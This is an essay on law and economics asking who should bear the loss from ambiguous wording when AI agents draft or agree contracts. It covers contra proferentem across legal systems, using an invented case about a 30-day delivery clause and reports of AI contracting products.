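# Who should bear the risk of ambiguity when AI systems draft binding texts

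## What ambiguity is and who can be made to bear it

Binding texts, such as contracts, statutes, regulations and treaties, create legal duties. A binding text is ambiguous when reasonable readers can interpret it in more than one way on the point in dispute. If those readers want different outcomes, one of them loses whichever reading prevails, and every legal system needs a way to decide who.

Who bears the loss from ambiguity depends on the kind of text. Contract law often puts it on the party that supplied the words, under a rule called contra proferentem. Courts tend to read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused, which leaves the loss with the state. Diplomats sometimes leave wording open on purpose so that no party has to concede yet. These practices developed around human drafters. AI systems now suggest, write and sometimes agree to contract terms, and governments have begun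 to use them for regulations and diplomacy. It is an open question whether the old practices still assign the loss sensibly.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and gaps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) opens by observing that "ambiguous" is itself ambiguous. It can mean doubtful in general or having several meanings. Only the second sense is useful for sorting legal disputes. The legal theorist Solum, in *The Interpretation-Construction Distinction* (2010), illustrates it with "cool", which can describe a cold room or a stylish trumpeter.

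Vagueness differs from ambiguity in that a vague word has borderline cases. Solum gives the example of "tall". Abraham Lincoln, at almost six foot four, was clearly tall, but a man of five foot eleven in the United States today is neither clearly tall nor clearly not. Knowing which sense of "tall" the speaker meant does not settle the borderline cases, because that sense has no sharp boundary. Kennedy's *Ambiguity and vagueness* also treats the two as distinct kinds of uncertainty, although people often discuss them together. A word can be both ambiguous and vague. "Cool" has several senses, and its temperature sense is vague.

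A gap is simpler: the text does not cover the matter at all.

If a Canadian firm promises to pay an American firm "50,000 dollars" without specifying Canadian or US dollars, the promise is ambiguous. A seller's promise to answer complaints "promptly" is vague. A sale contract has a gap if it fixes the price and the date but has no term on who insures the goods in transit.

The differences matter because each gives a court a different task. With the dollars, the court may well have a fact to find, since both firms may have meant American dollars. With "promptly", it has to set a limit that the word does not specify. With the insurance, it has to add a term, which courts do routinely. CALI's *Which Promises are Enforced?*, a contracts casebook, explains that all contracts are necessarily incomplete and that courts fill the gaps by creating default rules, which apply unless the parties have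 agreed otherwise. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, an international statement of contract law whose article on omitted terms appears in Unilex's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*, the court is to supply a term "appropriate in the circumstances", based on factors that include the parties' intention, the nature and purpose of the contract, good faith and reasonableness.

### A delivery that is either late or on time

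In this invented case, a late fee depends on the meaning of one word. A buyer and a supplier each use an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes steps towards a goal, such as negotiating or accepting terms, without approval of each step. Each firm is the user of its agent, and the company that supplied the agent is the provider. The two agents agree on delivery "within 30 days" of the order, with a late fee of €2,000 a day. The goods arrive on day 40.

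The buyer counts calendar days, so by its count the delivery is ten days late and the supplier owes €20,000. The supplier counts working days, and since forty consecutive days contain at most thirty of them, by its count the delivery is on time and it owes nothing. Nobody at either firm thought about the difference before the goods arrived.

If the goods had arrived on day 25, they would have been on time under both readings, and no one would have noticed the ambiguity. Much ambiguous wording probably survives in standard forms because it causes no trouble until the facts fall between the two readings. The drafter could have removed this ambiguity just by adding the word "calendar".

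### How a court reaches an answer

A court usually starts with the text. In the United States, many courts take guidance from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an unofficial but influential summary of the law. Under its section 202 (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Contract Law*), words take their generally prevailing meaning, and technical terms take their technical meaning when the deal belongs to that field, unless the parties have shown a different intention. In ordinary English "30 days" tends to mean calendar days, which favours the buyer, and some judges would look no further. The supplier has to give the court a reason to do so, for example by showing that firms in its trade quote delivery times in working days.

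Under Section 202, the court next reads the document as a whole, together with other documents from the same transaction, and gives great weight to the parties' main purpose if it can identify one. Suppose the payment clause gives the buyer "10 working days" to pay. The buyer will argue that the parties knew how to write "working" when they meant it. The supplier will argue that the contract measures time in working days. Both arguments are reasonable, and such conflicts are common at this stage. The parties' purpose may be a better guide. If the order mentioned a production line that would stop on day 31, the calendar reading becomes much more likely.

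Then the court turns to evidence from outside the text (extrinsic evidence), such as drafts, emails, past dealings and trade custom. It would help the supplier a great deal if five earlier orders on the same wording had each arrived around day 40 without complaint.

Real cases are less orderly than this sequence. Section 202 brings in "all the circumstances" in its first rule, and courts disagree about whether they may look outside the document before finding its words ambiguous. But the sequence shows what each kind of material can add and where the material runs out.

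When the evidence supports two readings equally, the court still has to give judgment, so it falls back on a default rule that decides who loses. It may read the clause against the party that supplied it. Or it may apply the burden of proof, under which the buyer, who is claiming €20,000, has to show that the supplier owes it and loses if the evidence is equal. The two rules can give opposite results. If the supplier's agent proposed the clause, the supplier pays under the first rule but not under the second.

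Solum calls the earlier steps interpretation, which discovers what the words mean, and this last step construction, which gives them legal effect. Section 200 of the Restatement, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, similarly defines interpretation as the ascertainment of meaning. For Solum, what a text means is a fact about language and its context, so arguments about fairness can't settle it. In construction, however, a court goes beyond the meaning of the words and needs a legal or moral reason for choosing one result over another. Solum writes mainly about the US Constitution but applies the distinction to contracts too.

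Solum thinks context usually resolves an ambiguity, with two exceptions. There may be too little evidence of the context, or the drafters may have deliberately chosen ambiguous words because they could not agree. These are cases of "irreducible ambiguity", and only construction can decide them.

That may be true of ambiguous language in general but misleading about the cases that reach a judge. Dave Hoffman, a contracts scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, made this point in *How AI Is Changing Contract Law with Dave Hoffman*, a March 2026 episode of the podcast AI and the Future of Law. He said that contested cases seldom have much evidence of what the parties meant, because with good evidence the parties would not be fighting over it. He added that judges mostly turn to dictionaries, which contain support for either side. If so, judges in some cases appear to be interpreting the text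 but are really deciding who should lose, without giving a reason.

### Who could bear the risk

To bear the risk of ambiguity is to lose by that last step. If the supplier's own emails spoke of "30 calendar days" and it loses for that reason, it has not borne the risk of ambiguity. The court has merely held it to its deal. If it loses because the evidence was level and a rule pointed at it, it has. The law cannot shift the first kind of loss without overriding what the parties agreed. It can put the second kind wherever there is a good reason to put it, and there are at least five candidates:

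- The user whose AI system wrote the words. This needs a prior step called attribution, by which the law treats an AI system's output as the act of a particular person or organisation.
- The other party, which had the phrase in front of it (or in front of its agent) and accepted it without asking which days it meant.
- The provider. It is not a party to the delivery contract, so no reading of "30 days" can make it pay. One of the two firms has to lose first and then try to recover the money from the provider, under their own contract or under general liability law.
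- The people governed by the text. They matter little in a sale of goods and a great deal in a tax code or a criminal statute, where those who must obey had no hand in the wording and cannot turn it down.
- Both parties equally, at €10,000 each. Courts seldom do this, since a judgment on what a clause means normally goes to one side.

In the delivery case, choosing which firm bears the loss only moves €20,000 from one to the other. The choice would affect later contracts more, because a firm that expects to lose money from unclear wording has a reason to look for it.

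### What AI systems do with contracts in 2026

Who could bear the risk of ambiguity depends on how much the AI system does, and products called "agents" vary widely in this. Some suggest wording to a lawyer, who decides whether to use it, while others agree on terms without human supervision.

Suggestion tools are now ordinary office software. In October, Microsoft became the fourth big AI company in five months to release a legal product, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (Ambrogi, 2026, *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*). The software works out how a clause should change and shows the edit in Word as a tracked change, which the lawyer can keep or reject. Over six months of early access to a forerunner, more than 1,800 users generated nearly 100,000 edits and kept roughly seven in ten. The lawyers were therefore not accepting every suggestion, but the figure does not show that they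 checked for double meanings. Nor do Microsoft's quality scores, which cover fluency, conciseness and relevance. Scoring for conciseness may even favour the more ambiguous wording, since "within 30 days" is more concise than "within 30 calendar days".

Despite its name, Uber's "Legal Redlining Agent" also only makes suggestions, and lawyers decide on every edit. According to FORSMILE's *UberのAI契約レビュー「Legal Redlining Agent」* (2026), the software takes the other side's edits to a draft and proposes to accept, reject or modify each one, with a comment and a flag for risky clauses. A fixed rule engine, rather than the language model, handles positions on which Uber will not bargain. Uber, which negotiates thousands of contracts a year, reports that average review time has fallen by more than 20%. It also reports an accuracy of 91% but doesn't explain how it measured this.

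Customers move gradually between the two sorts of product. Vladimir Keil, who runs the purchasing start-up Lio, described how in an October interview reported by 鲍 in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. No customer starts with a fully autonomous negotiator. At first a person approves each proposal in each round. As trust grows, customers let the system settle purchases worth thousands of dollars alone, then tens and even hundreds of thousands. Engineers stay involved in supply contracts worth hundreds of millions. Keil is describing his own company's product, but his reason for starting small is believable. He says large companies often did not negotiate purchases under $50,000 at all because they lacked the staff, so even a mediocre negotiator was an improvement.

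*AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that in November Amazon's cloud business began letting companies give an AI agent a budget and rules for buying on its software marketplace. The agent can then review contract terms and buy without waiting for a person. Matt Yanchyshyn, the Amazon vice president in charge, told Shao that the buyer is responsible for setting the limits. An executive at Vanta, a partner company, expected people to stay involved in deals of seven figures or more. According to *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators for binding supplier deals, in numbers no human team could handle.

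Machines have made contracts for a long time. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a range from the parking machine, whose owner fixed every term in advance, through airline pricing software to share-trading programs that strike deals at prices no person knows at the time. These all follow set rules, while an autonomous AI agent, at the far end of the range, sets terms by something closer to judgement. The important change for ambiguity is that the agent can choose words. A trading program puts a number into wording that people settled beforehand, so it has little chance to create an ambiguous phrase like "within 30 days".

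Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the clearest demonstration of agents acting on both sides of a deal. Anthropic had its Claude model interview 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then bargained for them in ordinary language, with no set protocol and no human sign-off. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which a weaker model represented some people. The stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker one sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them.

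This was a pilot among volunteers from one company, and Anthropic does not recommend deploying agents this way. It measured prices and satisfaction but did not test whether both sides understood the terms alike. Two of its features still apply to the delivery case. A ten-minute interview leaves most details of a deal to the agent, so there may be no human intention about "days" for a court to find. People who did not notice a worse price are also unlikely to notice an unclear clause.

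Delegation also scatters the evidence of agreement. *Contracting By Agent* (Patel, 2026), by a lawyer at the American firm FBT Gibbons, describes how users once agreed with a single click, whereas their agreement is now spread across their first instruction, standing settings, software permissions and the agent's final step. In one example, a purchasing agent places a routine order after the supplier has changed its liability terms, and no person reads the new version. Patel expects the side least able to reconstruct what happened to bear more of the loss, and advises companies to keep the exact terms in force at the time of purchase, along with a log that separates the user's instructions from the system's inferences.

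Patel rightly disagrees with Anthropic's conclusion from its experiment that legal frameworks for such transactions "simply don't exist yet". As Patel argues, courts already have rules on notice, agency and assent, and will apply them to the new facts. But they have had little practice. Hoffman finds little case law on contracts made by algorithms, partly because the systems work well much of the time, and expects judges to look for analogous older cases.

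## The rule that reads unclear contracts against their drafter

Contra proferentem is the obvious older rule to apply when two AI agents have agreed on "within 30 days". A court that finds a term ambiguous adopts the reading that hurts the party who supplied it (the proferens). In the delivery case, the supplier therefore pays if its agent proposed the clause and the law treats the agent's words as the supplier's own.

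The court can choose only among readings that the words reasonably allow. It can't read "30 days" as 20 days just because that would cost the supplier more.

Which reading counts against the drafter depends on the dispute. Suppose the supplier's form gives the supplier "30 days" to deliver and the buyer "30 days" to pay, without saying whether these are calendar or working days. A court applying the rule would count calendar days in a dispute over late delivery, because the shorter period hurts the supplier, and working days in a dispute over late payment, because the longer period does. The same phrase would then mean 30 days for delivery and about six weeks for payment. A court would probably try to avoid that, since judges usually presume that a phrase keeps one meaning throughout a document. But the official comment on the Restatement's version of the rule accepts that the outcome depends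 on the parties' positions in the lawsuit, and therefore treats the rule as partly one of construction, not only of interpretation.

The rule comes from Roman law. In a stipulatio, a formal oral promise, the creditor worded the question and the debtor answered "I promise", so any ambiguity counted against the creditor. Edward Coke, the seventeenth-century English judge, gave the common law its formula, that the words of a deed count more strongly against whoever put them forward. His contemporary Francis Bacon thought this made people "watchful in their own business". *Flipping the Script* (Horton, 2009), a history and defence of the rule in American law, reports that courts from ancient Rome to Victorian England used it only when other guides to meaning had failed. The rule survives, although English lawyers have complained for centuries that it is hard to apply and produces arbitrary results.

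### Who loses under each wording

Legal systems phrase the rule differently, and the phrasing can move the whole loss from one side to the other.

Under section 206 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a court choosing among reasonable meanings generally prefers the one that works against "the party who supplies the words or from whom a writing otherwise proceeds". The rule depends on where the words came from, not on whether the supplier's agent was careless or the buyer's agent could have spotted the problem.

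Under section 1654 of California's Civil Code, courts instead read unclear language against "the party who caused the uncertainty to exist". That is usually the party who supplied the words. But suppose the supplier's agent offers delivery "within 30 calendar days" and the buyer's agent deletes "calendar" while tidying the draft. The buyer caused the uncertainty, even though the supplier wrote nearly all the words, so the buyer should lose under the California wording if no evidence shows what the deletion meant. Under section 206, the parties could argue at length about who supplied the clause.

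Like section 206, Article 4.6 of the UNIDROIT Principles favors reading an unclear term against the party that supplied it. According to the official commentary, the less the parties negotiated the term after one of them proposed it, the stronger the case for reading it against the proposer.

Under article 1190 of the French Code civil, in force since 2016, a court in doubt reads a negotiated contract against the creditor and in favour of the debtor, and a standard-form contract against the party who proposed it. The creditor is the party owed the duty in dispute. In the delivery case, the supplier owes delivery, so the buyer is the creditor. If the agents really negotiated the contract, the buyer therefore loses even when the supplier's agent wrote every word. The rule for negotiated contracts keeps the Roman preference for the debtor, although the creditor no longer recites the terms.

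The consumer rules depend on who the parties are. Article 5 of the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms gives a consumer the most favourable reading of a doubtful written term, and section 69 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 does the same for any term of a consumer contract that could have different meanings. Both make an exception for proceedings to stop a trader from using a term. Without that exception, the trader could defend a harsh clause by pointing to a lenient reading it had never given any customer.

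The directive covers terms "offered to the consumer", so it probably would not cover a clause that the consumer's own AI agent had proposed. The British section has no such wording, so on its face even that clause, if unclear, would be read in the consumer's favour.

The table shows the result for the delivery case when the evidence of meaning is level.

| Rule | Court reads the clause against | If the supplier's agent proposed it | If the buyer's agent proposed it |
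|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement § 206 | Whoever supplied the words | Supplier pays €20,000 | Supplier pays nothing |
| California § 1654 | Whoever caused the uncertainty | Supplier pays, unless the buyer's edits made the clause unclear | Supplier pays nothing, unless its own edits did |
| UNIDROIT art. 4.6 | Whoever supplied the term | Supplier pays | Supplier pays nothing |
| Code civil art. 1190, negotiated contract | The creditor of the duty | Supplier pays nothing | Supplier pays nothing |
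| Code civil art. 1190, standard form | Whoever proposed the contract | Supplier pays | Supplier pays nothing |
| EU and UK consumer rules, if the buyer is a consumer | The trader | Supplier pays | Supplier pays in the UK; doubtful in the EU |

Most of these rules require a court to find out which party a clause came from. That is easy with a printed form but harder when two AI systems have passed a draft back and forth forty times.

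### Before the other evidence or after it

The wordings also leave partly open when the court applies the rule. Suppose again that the supplier's agent proposed the clause, and that the supplier can prove that the five earlier orders arrived around day 40. Under the tie-breaking version of contra proferentem, the court looks at those orders first. They suggest that the parties counted working days, which resolves the ambiguity, so the court doesn't need the rule. Under the strict version, the court applies the rule as soon as it finds that "30 days" has two reasonable meanings, and the supplier loses whatever its evidence.

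So under the strict version, the drafter bears the loss both when the evidence is evenly balanced and when the drafter could have proved what both sides meant.

Horton describes the strict version as a kind of strict liability for imprecision and traces it to American insurance. In the nineteenth century, insurers began selling standard life and fire policies to people who had no say in the terms. The turning point was *First National Bank v. Hartford Fire Insurance Co.* in 1877. The US Supreme Court admitted that the insurer's reading was "most consistent with the literal import of the terms" but ruled against the insurer because the insurer's own people had prepared the policy. Dozens of decisions followed.

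The sums can be large. In *Rusthoven v. Commercial Standard Insurance Co.* (1986), a truck rental agency with 67 vehicles had a policy with a limit of $25,000 per vehicle. The Minnesota Supreme Court read the policy to provide 67 times that limit, or $1,675,000, for a single accident.

Courts then applied the strict version to mortgages, leases, bills of lading and at least one agreement to build an ice plant. At first they paid little attention to which side was weaker. One court read a contract in favour of a Coca-Cola bottler that had signed a railway's draft without changing a word. Another read an employment agreement against the employee, who had written it. Judges began to confine the strict version to "contracts of adhesion" from the 1940s, after the legal scholar Friedrich Kessler popularised that term for forms that a stronger party offers on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. In 1964,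 a judge described the court's duty between firms of similar strength as reading the words with "icy neutrality".

The question remained unsettled in California. In 1968 its supreme court decided *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. G. W. Thomas Drayage & Rigging Co.*, about a contractor that had promised to "indemnify" the utility against all loss and had then damaged a turbine. A lower court had read the utility's form against the utility. The supreme court set that decision aside and told judges to consider, at least provisionally, any credible evidence of what the parties had meant, which fits the tie-breaking version of the rule. Three years later, in *Tahoe National Bank v. Phillips*, the same court refused to let a bank's testimony change the reading of the bank's own form, which fits the strict version. Horton found that later courts had cited *Pacific Gas* 3,141 times by April 2008, while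 only four published decisions after 1978 had cited *Tahoe* on contract principles.

The counts are not directly comparable, because *Pacific Gas* is a leading case on evidence generally. But Horton's conclusion that the strict version was in decline has other support. In 2005 the Michigan Supreme Court overruled half a century of its own decisions and held that it is legally irrelevant whether a form was offered on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. The decline is far from complete. According to an outline of contract law from the Association of Corporate Counsel, US courts are divided on whether to apply the rule before or after considering outside evidence.

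As written, Section 1654 looks like a tie-breaker, because it applies only to uncertainty that the code's other rules leave unresolved. Section 206 doesn't specify when a court should apply its rule.

Horton proposes a middle position, a rebuttable presumption against the drafter of a standard form. The presumption would be strongest for clauses that set out what the firm must do and weaker for clauses on matters like arbitration, because Horton thinks the strict version mainly serves to give a standard-form promise the same meaning for everyone. A drafter could also rebut the presumption by proving that it could not easily have made the words clearer. Horton's example is a firm that promised to keep computers "in operating condition" long before anyone knew of the Y2K bug. The supplier in the delivery case could not make this argument, since one extra word would have made the clause clear.

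### When a firm calls its own form ambiguous

A firm has little reason to call its own form ambiguous under the strict version of the rule, but it sometimes has a reason to under the tie-breaking version, and American class actions show why.

In a class action, one customer sues on behalf of thousands. The judge must first certify the class, which usually requires finding that the questions common to all its members outweigh the individual ones. If the form is ambiguous and the court must hear evidence of what the parties meant before turning to contra proferentem, the firm can argue that each customer may have meant something different, even though their forms were identical. If the court agrees, it would need thousands of separate inquiries and would not certify the class. Few people sue alone over a small overcharge, so the firm often faces no further claims.

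Courts have accepted this argument. In *Mann v. GTE Mobilnet of Birmingham* (1999), a phone company had promised to bill "per minute" but rounded fractions of a minute up. The Alabama Supreme Court thought the phrase ambiguous, expected the evidence to vary from customer to customer, and refused to allow a class action. A year later, a federal court in Missouri considered a life insurance policy under which premiums were "planned" to stop at 65, but the insurer kept demanding them. The court found two plausible readings, required outside evidence before it would apply contra proferentem, and held that this made a class action unworkable. In both cases, the firm had written the unclear words and benefited from the ambiguity.

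Horton opens the article with a more famous example, the litigation over radiators in Ford's F-150 pickup trucks. Customers had bought towing or cooling packages that Ford described to its dealers as including a "radiator upgrade" or "upgraded radiator", but they received the standard radiator, which was 1.02 inches thick, instead of the 1.42-inch one. Ford counted 457,117 affected trucks. Its witness, a marketing manager, testified that "the phrase upgraded radiator is really ambiguous" and could mean a different part or something else.

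Ford's position looks less strange in the court record than in Horton's summary. Conti (2006), ruling in *Zeno v. Ford Motor Co* on a class of Pennsylvania buyers, explained that the phrase appeared in a dealer ordering guide that few customers saw. The window sticker on Zeno's truck listed a $350 towing package without specifying a radiator. So Ford was calling its dealer communications ambiguous, and it disputed that the window sticker was a contract. Ford also read "upgraded" as describing cooling performance, and its tests showed that the thinner radiator met the standard. But an internal pricing form attributed $98 of the package price to the radiator upgrade, and a member of the marketing team had written in an email, "We did not false advertise, we mis-built."

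Judge Conti certified the class without deciding what the phrase meant. She reasoned that outside evidence might be necessary but consisted largely of Ford's standard documents, which were the same for every buyer. Courts may therefore not always face the choice Horton describes between applying the strict version and losing the class. If the outside evidence comes from the firm's own files, a court can use the tie-breaking version and still decide the question once for the whole class.

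Ford did better in Texas, where Valdez (2004), in *Ford Motor Company v. Edmond Ocanas*, reversed the certification of both a state and a nationwide class. Each buyer had to prove reliance on Ford's description, and nobody had worked out how the laws of the different states would apply. The ambiguity of "upgraded radiator" played no part in that decision, so the Alabama and Missouri cases are better evidence that a firm can profit from its own unclear words.

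### Text that no single party chose

The rule needs an identifiable drafter, or proferens, and some contracts don't have one. In *Pacifico v. Pacifico* (2007), a dispute over a divorce settlement, each spouse had written one version of the agreement, and the New Jersey Supreme Court found no single drafter to read it against. Some American courts took a similar view a century ago when both sides' lawyers had approved the text. This exception isn't clear-cut, because one party usually typed the disputed clause even if both discussed it. Courts differ on whether to look at who wrote that clause or at the whole negotiation.

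The policyholder can also be the drafter. Law Journal Newsletters' *Returning Contra Proferentem to Its Roots* (2012) describes large companies whose insurance brokers write the policy, offer it to several insurers, and refuse the changes the insurers request. Reading such a policy against the insurer, as judges habitually do with insurance, would punish the party that had tried to change the words. Under the plain terms of section 206, the policyholder should lose because it supplied the words. The policyholder's size alone is a weaker argument for ruling against it. Horton cites a federal appeals court's statement that New York has no general rule denying sophisticated businesses the benefit of contra proferentem.

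Sometimes the law dictates a contract's wording, as with the fire insurance policies that some American states prescribe. According to the Restatement's comment on section 206, the rule does not directly apply there, because neither side chose the language. But the comment adds that legislatures often copy wording that insurers had already used and courts had already read against them, and then the old reading normally carries over. It also notes that insurers are more likely than their customers to have helped write the official form.

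English judges have gone further and given the rule only a small role in commercial cases generally. In *Persimmon Homes v. Ove Arup* (2017), a group of housebuilders had hired engineers under a contract that said "Liability for any claim in relation to asbestos is excluded." The builders argued that this excluded only claims that the engineers had caused asbestos to be there, so they could still sue the engineers for failing to find it. They asked the court to resolve any doubt against the engineers, who were relying on the exclusion. The Court of Appeal thought the sentence clear. Lord Justice Jackson added that contra proferentem now has a very limited role in commercial contracts between parties of equal bargaining power.

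If two firms' agents bargained on equal terms, an English court would probably try hard to find the better reading of "30 days" from the language and commercial setting before asking whose agent proposed the phrase. The court could then avoid identifying a proferens, but only if one reading is better.

### The bidder's duty to ask

All the limits so far concern the drafter. US government procurement adds one that concerns the other side.

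Courts apply contra proferentem to federal procurement contracts. The rule fits well there because an agency writes the specification for a building or a machine, and the companies that bid on it have little chance to change the words. In *WPC Enterprises v. United States* (1963), a manufacturer of generator sets disagreed with the government about whether certain parts had to come from the makers named in the specification. The Court of Claims, which then heard such cases, found both readings reasonable and ruled for the manufacturer. It explained that a bidder does not normally have to ask about every possible difference in interpretation, but may have to ask about a major discrepancy, an obvious omission or a drastic conflict between provisions.

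Such an obvious problem is called a patent ambiguity. In *Beacon Construction v. United States*, a dispute from the same year about weatherstripping in a housing project, the court held that a bidder who knows of a problem and does not ask about it cannot rely on the rule against the drafter. Under later decisions, the court first decides whether the ambiguity was patent. If it was, a contractor that failed to ask before bidding loses, even if its reading was reasonable. The court considers whether the contractor's reading was reasonable only if the ambiguity was latent, or hidden. If the reading was reasonable, the court holds the government to it.

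Suppose an agency's drawings show 60 fire doors but its written schedule lists 40. A builder notices the mismatch, prices 40 without asking about it, wins as the lowest bidder and later demands extra payment for the other 20. The builder would have a good claim under contra proferentem alone, since the government wrote both documents, but the patent-ambiguity doctrine requires it to install the 20 doors at its own expense. If the builder had asked, the agency could have corrected the figure for every bidder before any of them set a price.

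It is hard to decide whether an ambiguity is obvious. In *Metric Constructors v. NASA* (1999), the parties disagreed about whether the contractor had to replace every lamp at the end of the job or only those that had burned out. The federal appeals court looked at evidence of trade practice, concluded that the ambiguity was latent (not obvious) and read the contract against NASA. Someone outside the trade might have thought the same sentence was clear, or that it was obviously defective.

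Applied to the delivery contract, the doctrine would require the buyer's agent to ask about any obvious ambiguity. "Within 30 days" alone is probably a latent ambiguity, since businesses write it every day without trouble. If the payment clause a few lines below says "10 working days", the ambiguity is easier to see, and a court might expect a careful reader to ask which kind of days the delivery clause means. Courts have based that standard on what a reasonable human contractor would notice. However, the doctrine belongs to government contracts, and ordinary commercial law has no general duty of this kind.

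### Arbitration clauses after Lamps Plus

The US Supreme Court has stopped judges from using contra proferentem to allow class arbitration, even when a single party wrote the form. In 2016 a hacker tricked an employee of Lamps Plus, a lighting retailer, into disclosing tax information about some 1,300 workers. One of them, Frank Varela, sued on behalf of the group after somebody filed a false tax return in his name. A federal appeals court found the arbitration clause in his employment papers ambiguous about whether workers could arbitrate as a group, so it applied California's rule against the drafter and allowed class arbitration.

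The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that courts apply contra proferentem only after failing to discover what the parties intended, so its result cannot show that they agreed to anything. The Federal Arbitration Act requires agreement before a company has to face class arbitration, and here it prevails over state law. Under the holding, neither silence nor ambiguity is enough to authorise class arbitration (Horton 2026, *Do Arbitrators Follow the Law?*). Justice Kagan argued in dissent that California applies the rule to every kind of contract, and that the federal act gives courts no reason to displace such a neutral rule.

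In *Lamps Plus*, the employee bore the loss from an unclear clause that the company had written. In 1995 the same Court had applied contra proferentem against a brokerage firm whose arbitration clause left it unclear whether customers could recover punitive damages, and *Lamps Plus* did not overrule that case. The decision is limited to consent to class arbitration, but its description of the rule matters more widely. The majority treats contra proferentem as a way of assigning a loss on policy grounds, and a court that accepts this has no reason to use the rule while good evidence of meaning remains.

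### Opting out

Firms can usually exclude the rule by adding a sentence to the contract. A typical clause records that both parties took part in the drafting and that no presumption will apply against either. Laster and Adams (2017), in *Nice Try*, point to contracts on EDGAR, the US securities regulator's public database, that disclaim contra proferentem, another traditional canon, or both. They see such clauses as attempts to pre-empt judges' discretion. In merger agreements, lawyers seem more likely to ask for such a clause when disputes would go to a court that considers a wide range of context, where they expect judges to use more of these canons.

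Opt-outs from the rule are surprisingly rare, even in contracts between sophisticated firms, which have the means and good reason to include them. Courts in California, New York and Delaware all invoke contra proferentem in commercial disputes, but it is often unclear from their opinions whether the rule decided the case or was added to support a result the judge had reached on other grounds. A firm that leaves the rule in place accepts a risk that its lawyers can't easily estimate. The cases also don't fit the view that the rule mostly protects weaker parties.

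Part of the trouble is that one Latin phrase, *contra proferentem*, covers two uses of the rule. Judges use it to protect consumers who could not change the wording of a form, but between firms its proper use is to break ties. Kastner and Leib (2019) argue in *Contract Creep* that doctrines developed for one kind of contract move back and forth between consumer and commercial cases. A court deciding a dispute between two manufacturers can then quote a sentence from an insurance case and apply the strict consumer version of the rule. Leib and Thel (2016) found little earlier work on how the rule operates in practice, which may help explain why the confusion lasted.

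A shift towards textualism, the approach that keeps judges close to the words of the document, could make the rule more important. Ghodoosi and Kastner (2024), in *Big Data on Contract Interpretation*, found such a shift in a large-scale data analysis of contract disputes in California. A judge who sets aside emails and past dealings will more often be left with two readings and no way to choose between them, and under the tie-breaking version of the rule the drafter then loses. The shift could also make the rule less important, if judges who stay close to the text become more willing to declare it clear.

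The opt-outs may be missing for innocent reasons. Lawyers copy old templates, and at signing neither side knows which clause will cause trouble or who will have written it. An opt-out also does less than it seems to. If the buyer and the supplier in the delivery case had excluded contra proferentem and the evidence were evenly balanced, a court would probably decide by the burden of proof, and the buyer would get nothing even if the supplier's agent had written the clause.

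## Why the drafter should bear the loss, and whether the reasons hold for AI

A firm that excludes contra proferentem swaps one default rule for another, and whether that is a good trade depends on what the rule is for. Judges usually point to the drafter's control over the words. Horton objects that this control explains when a court should apply the rule but not why. Penalizing drafters for using their control badly needs some further purpose. Judges and scholars have suggested several: to get clear contracts at the lowest cost, to make the better-informed party disclose what it knows, to protect the weaker party, and to give a mass-produced term a single meaning. All of these depend on what people can know and do before they sign, which AI systems may change.

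### The drafter can fix the words most cheaply

The economic argument rests on the premise that drafters choose the words and can therefore find and fix an unclear phrase more cheaply than the other side. It also depends on drafters fixing the phrase if they expect to lose money otherwise, and on the fix costing less than the disputes it prevents. If all this is true, putting the loss on the drafter is the cheapest way to get clear contracts.

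Some invented numbers for the delivery contract illustrate this. Suppose there is a 1% chance that "within 30 days" will lead to a dispute, which would cost the loser €35,000 (the €20,000 at stake plus €15,000 in legal costs). A party that knows it would lose therefore faces an expected loss of €350. The drafter can clarify the clause for €50, because it only has to reread its own text and add a word. The other side would spend €200 to study someone else's text, notice the problem, raise it and wait for an answer.

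Either party would clarify the clause if it had to bear the loss, since €50 and €200 are both less than €350. The contract ends up clear in both cases, but clarifying it costs €150 less if the drafter bears the loss.

Now suppose that AI checking cuts both costs to €1. Whichever party expects to bear the loss would still clarify, so it no longer matters which one bears it. But one of them must expect to, because otherwise neither has a reason to spend even €1. Cheaper checking also makes rarer problems worth fixing. A phrase with a one in 10,000 chance of causing the same dispute has an expected loss of €3.50, which justifies a €1 check but not a €50 one.

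The result is different if only one side has the AI system.

| Who has AI checking | Drafter's cost to clarify | Other side's cost to clarify | Effect of putting the loss on the drafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | €50 | €200 | Saves €150 |
| Only the drafter | €1 | €200 | Saves €199 |
| Both | €1 | €1 | No difference |
| Only the other side | €50 | €1 | Costs €49 more |

So the argument gets stronger if only the drafter has AI and turns against the rule if only the other side does.

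The model leaves out, among other things, that the €20,000 only moves from one firm to the other. Clarifying therefore saves the two firms together only the expected legal costs, 1% of €15,000, or €150. That justifies spending €50 on clarification but not €200, although the other side would spend €200 to protect itself. This slightly strengthens the case for making the drafter bear the loss.

A supplier that spends €50 on clearer drafting can add €50 to its price. The buyer may then end up paying for the precaution, but the total cost is still €50.

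Uncertain courts are a bigger problem. Horton expresses the drafter's decision as an inequality. The drafter clarifies if

C < P₁ × [X + P₂ × Y]

where C is the cost of revising the contract, P₁ the probability of a lawsuit, X the drafter's litigation costs, P₂ the probability that it loses and Y its liability. The delivery example assumes that P₂ is 1. If the drafter has an even chance of winning, but pays its €15,000 in litigation costs either way, the right-hand side falls from €350 to €250. That would still justify spending €50.

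But a revision only helps if it changes how a court will rule, and Horton doubts that drafters can predict this under the strict version of the rule. The drafter still loses with a better-worded clause if a judge finds another plausible reading, and judges have sometimes found ambiguity where there was hardly any. If a €50 revision cuts the chance of a dispute from 1% to 0.9%, it saves an average of €35, so the drafter has no financial reason to make it. The drafter would make the same revision for €1, so cheap checking answers part of this objection.

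### Insurers that already know their wording is unclear

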